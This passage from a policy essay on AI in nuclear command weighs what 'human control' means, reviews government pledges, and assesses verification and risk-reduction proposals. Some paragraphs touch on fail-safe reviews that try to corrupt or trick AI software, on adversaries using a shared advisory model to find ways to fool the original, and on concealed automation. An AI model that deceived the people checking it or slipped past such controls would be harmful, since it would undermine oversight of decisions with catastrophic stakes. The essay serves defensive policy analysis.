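The scenario also removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is getting the target to believe it. In both nuclear versions, participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real target would have to guess whether the threat was genuine. Putin could announce an automatic system and secretly keep a way to stop it, which would give him the benefit of the threat without the danger. Because NATO would know this, it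 might not believe him. Explicit threats also had drawbacks, since they increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

Someone may therefore be tempted to build such a system, or may pretend to have one, but Schwartz and Horowitz stress that none of this is a reason to build it.

### What human control means

"Human control" can describe two quite different things, and a state can have one without the other.

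- **Control of the launch order** exists if no nuclear weapon launches until an authorised person, who is free to refuse, deliberately orders it in response to the events at hand.
- **Control of the information** exists if that person, or staff who answer to that person, can trace the main claims to their evidence, check them by a route that does not depend on the same software, and do both before the deadline.

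The words "in response to the events at hand" are necessary because switching on a doomsday machine is also a deliberate human act. Without them, the fully automatic system Korobushin described would count as being under human control.

| Arrangement | Control of the launch order | Control of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system that someone switched on earlier | No | No |
| President approves within two minutes | Yes, if silence means no launch | Only if a quick independent check is ready |
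| President sees only an AI summary | Yes | No |
| Officer decides under delegated authority | Yes, but the president does not hold it | Depends on what the officer can still find out |

If the present rules stayed the same, an American president would have about two minutes to decide after radar detected a hypersonic glider. People can still keep control under a short deadline. For example, an officer can compare an alarm with the raw satellite picture very quickly if the picture is already on the screen. But if missiles launch unless the president objects in time, the president no longer controls the order, because doing nothing would start a war.

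A president who sees only an AI summary is in a different position, and more time would help only if someone used it to check the information behind the summary. The definition includes the president's staff because presidents have always relied on summaries and have never checked satellite data themselves. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials traced the report to its origin and found the chatbot's mistake, so they had control of the information, though they used it very late.

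The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) similarly argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough if that person relies on AI-generated assessments or has to use AI just to keep up.

Engineers sometimes deliberately remove operators' control of the information. According to Ryabikhin, the designers of the Soviet warning satellites planned to let operators judge the situation from a visual channel as well as the automatic one, but the visual channel was later eliminated. The chief designers argued that highly qualified experts had written and tested the algorithm, whereas operators had less training and might be emotional. This argument is reasonable for a typical error, but the picture from the satellites helped Petrov's crew to recognise the false alarm of 1983. An operator without a picture has to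 accept the computer's assessment or wait for radar.

Delegated authority counts as human control of the launch order because a person still decides. Both the officers in Perimetr's bunker and a British submarine commander who opens the prime minister's letter would have that control. But the bunker officers might know only that sensors had registered explosions and that contact with Moscow had been lost. A pledge of "human control" would allow these arrangements, so it offers no protection against a frightened or badly informed officer.

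### What governments have promised

Britain, France and the United States made the broadest promise in a 2022 working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They committed to maintaining "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" extends the promise to the information behind a launch order, but Shanahan points out that the wording does not mention AI. "Involvement" is also a weak requirement, because an analyst could meet it by glancing at an AI report before forwarding it.

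In its Nuclear Posture Review of the same year, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for the same range of actions, and also for decisions to end nuclear use. A draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained similar language, but the final version, which about 60 countries have endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was an important step for China, but it is not binding and covers only the decision itself. American law is similarly narrow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* quotes a section of the defence act for 2025 in which Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution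 of decisions by the President". The quoted words are a statement of policy about carrying out the president's decision and do not cover what the president knows when making it.

| Commitment | Covers the launch order? | Covers the information? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and US, 2022 | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Political statement |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Yes, in general terms | National policy document |
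| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Yes | No | Non-binding agreement |
| US defence act for 2025 | Yes | Not in the quoted words | Statement of policy in law |

Horowitz does not list Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea among the states that have made such promises. Russia requires a second official to cosign a launch order, which favours human control, but Perimetr exists for when nobody is left to give that order. Ryabikhin also reports that a newer command system will be able to send orders directly to the launchers, which could leave fewer people with a chance to refuse.

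A UN General Assembly resolution addressed the risks of AI in nuclear command in late 2025, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an international expert body, has proposed legally binding limits. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) identified considerable obstacles to a full arms-control treaty, partly because governments were too unsure of AI's risks and benefits to know what they would be giving up.

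American policy on the launch order seems unchanged since the Biden administration. General Cotton told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". But Shanahan notes that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan does not mention further talks with China on the subject.

The information behind the order is changing faster. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the current head of STRATCOM as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help to analyse and interpret huge streams of data. This goes well beyond Cotton's talk a year earlier of bridging a gap. This use of AI does not break the 2022 promise, because people may still check everything the software produces. But American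 commanders now rely on AI for work that could inform a nuclear decision, and the public has no way to know how much checking takes place.

### Whether a rival could believe a pledge

A promise of human control is easy to make, and a government that had secretly automated its forces would also have good reason to make it. Suppose a rival sees a 30 per cent chance that a state has secretly automated its forces. Suppose also that 95 per cent of states with human control would make the promise, as would 80 per cent of states with secret automation. Hearing the promise should lower the rival's estimate only to about 27 per cent.

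Evidence that is harder to fake would be more informative. For example, a state could invite foreign officers to an exercise in which its crews receive a false warning and refuse to launch. If, to use invented numbers, half of the states with human control would do this but only a tenth of those with secret automation, seeing the exercise would lower the estimated probability of secret automation from 30 to about 8 per cent. The exercise would be much less convincing if a dishonest state could easily stage one.

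Inspecting the software directly would run into the problem Lin described, because a government could disguise its code. Wehsener and colleagues mention one possible answer, zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical methods for proving a fact about data or a program without revealing its contents. A state might use one to prove that a certain program never issues a launch command without a human code. But the proof would apply only to that program, so the rival would still not know whether a different one was connected to the missiles.

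Physical evidence is easier to collect, though it is indirect. According to Ryabikhin, nearly 6,000 officers are on duty at Russia's missile posts. If Russia withdrew many of them, others might notice and would have good reason to worry. But the officers' continued presence would not show that the system needed them.

A pledge that rivals believe also has a drawback for the state that makes it. A rival that is sure only a human can order retaliation may conclude that it could prevent retaliation by killing a few people. Britain avoids this problem with its letters to submarine commanders, because a human still makes the decision and the submarines are hard to find. A state without such a force may prefer to keep its rivals uncertain about whether retaliation requires a human order.

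### Which beliefs the proposals would change

Exchanging doctrine would mainly change what a rival believes about a state's intentions. Participants in the project by Wehsener and colleagues thought that unclear red lines on AI in nuclear command could be highly destabilising. Officials could explain which tasks they give to AI, which they forbid and what they would treat as an attack on their command system. These explanations might be false, but a rival could compare them with what it sees in exercises. Even a partly trusted explanation would leave the rival with less to guess than the KGB had when it counted cars at the White House.

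National fail-safe reviews would change what a government believes about its own systems. These are independent, periodic checks of whether nuclear weapons and everything connected to them are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct one that takes AI into account, because examiners in older reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that examiners try to corrupt the software or trick it into false answers, and watch people use it when they are tired, distracted or under pressure.

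These reviews are the most practical of the proposals, because a state can start one without anyone else's consent and benefits even if its rivals do nothing. They directly address the overconfidence that Horowitz considers most dangerous. A review should also establish where AI already influences nuclear intelligence, which Shanahan fears decision-makers may not know. But it would go out of date whenever engineers changed the software, and would do little to reassure a rival unless the government published some of the findings.

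An agreement on autonomous incidents would change what a rival believes about a particular event. If an American underwater drone on a survey strayed into waters where Chinese missile submarines patrol, Beijing might think the United States was starting to hunt its submarines. Horowitz proposes a forum in which states would tell one another about such systems and explain accidents, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. He thinks the original reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. A new version would be harder to make work, because no outsider can see whether a drone acted on its own, and a state could describe a deliberate probe as a software fault. He expects it to be most useful in peacetime, when states have more reason to protect their reputation for honesty.

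Geist and Lohn suggested limits on basing weapons near mobile launchers. These would change what a rival believes an attack could achieve, whether or not the AI worked. Under Li's formula, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour would require about one warhead if the missile took five minutes to arrive, eight if it took 14 minutes and 37 if it took half an hour, a difference that even perfect software could not make up. The limits would also address a fear that at least one senior Russian has stated openly, since Yesin was talking about missiles in Europe rather than algorithms.

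Limits on weapons are difficult to verify at sea. Inspectors can count missile launchers at a land base and satellites can photograph an airfield, but a state will not reveal where its submarines are. A limit that left out submarines would not cover some of the weapons best able to approach unseen. Wehsener and colleagues also list limits on sending AI systems into contested areas. These would be much harder to check than limits on weapons, because a drone looks the same whatever software it carries.

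Sharing an advisory model with an adversary would change how the adversary expects a state to respond to its actions. The adversary might use its copy to find ways to trick the original. A more basic problem is that today's language models often change their advice on escalation when someone repeats the question, so the copy could give the adversary different advice from what the other side's president received. The adversary would also have to trust that the copy matched the version in use and that the president would follow its advice. A written description of doctrine would be safer and probably more informative.

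Horowitz also warns that any agreement that involves sharing information might reveal capabilities or help a rival improve its own AI, which would make Washington especially cautious about China. He would start with techniques that make systems safer without making them more powerful, as coded locks do by preventing unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, but he concedes that nobody yet knows what the AI equivalent would be.

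Horowitz also expects the states least sure of their second strike to be the least willing to promise human control, because they have the most to gain from an automatic trigger. If he is right, the order of negotiations matters, because a basing limit that made Russian or North Korean launchers safer would also make it easier for those states to keep a promise of human control.
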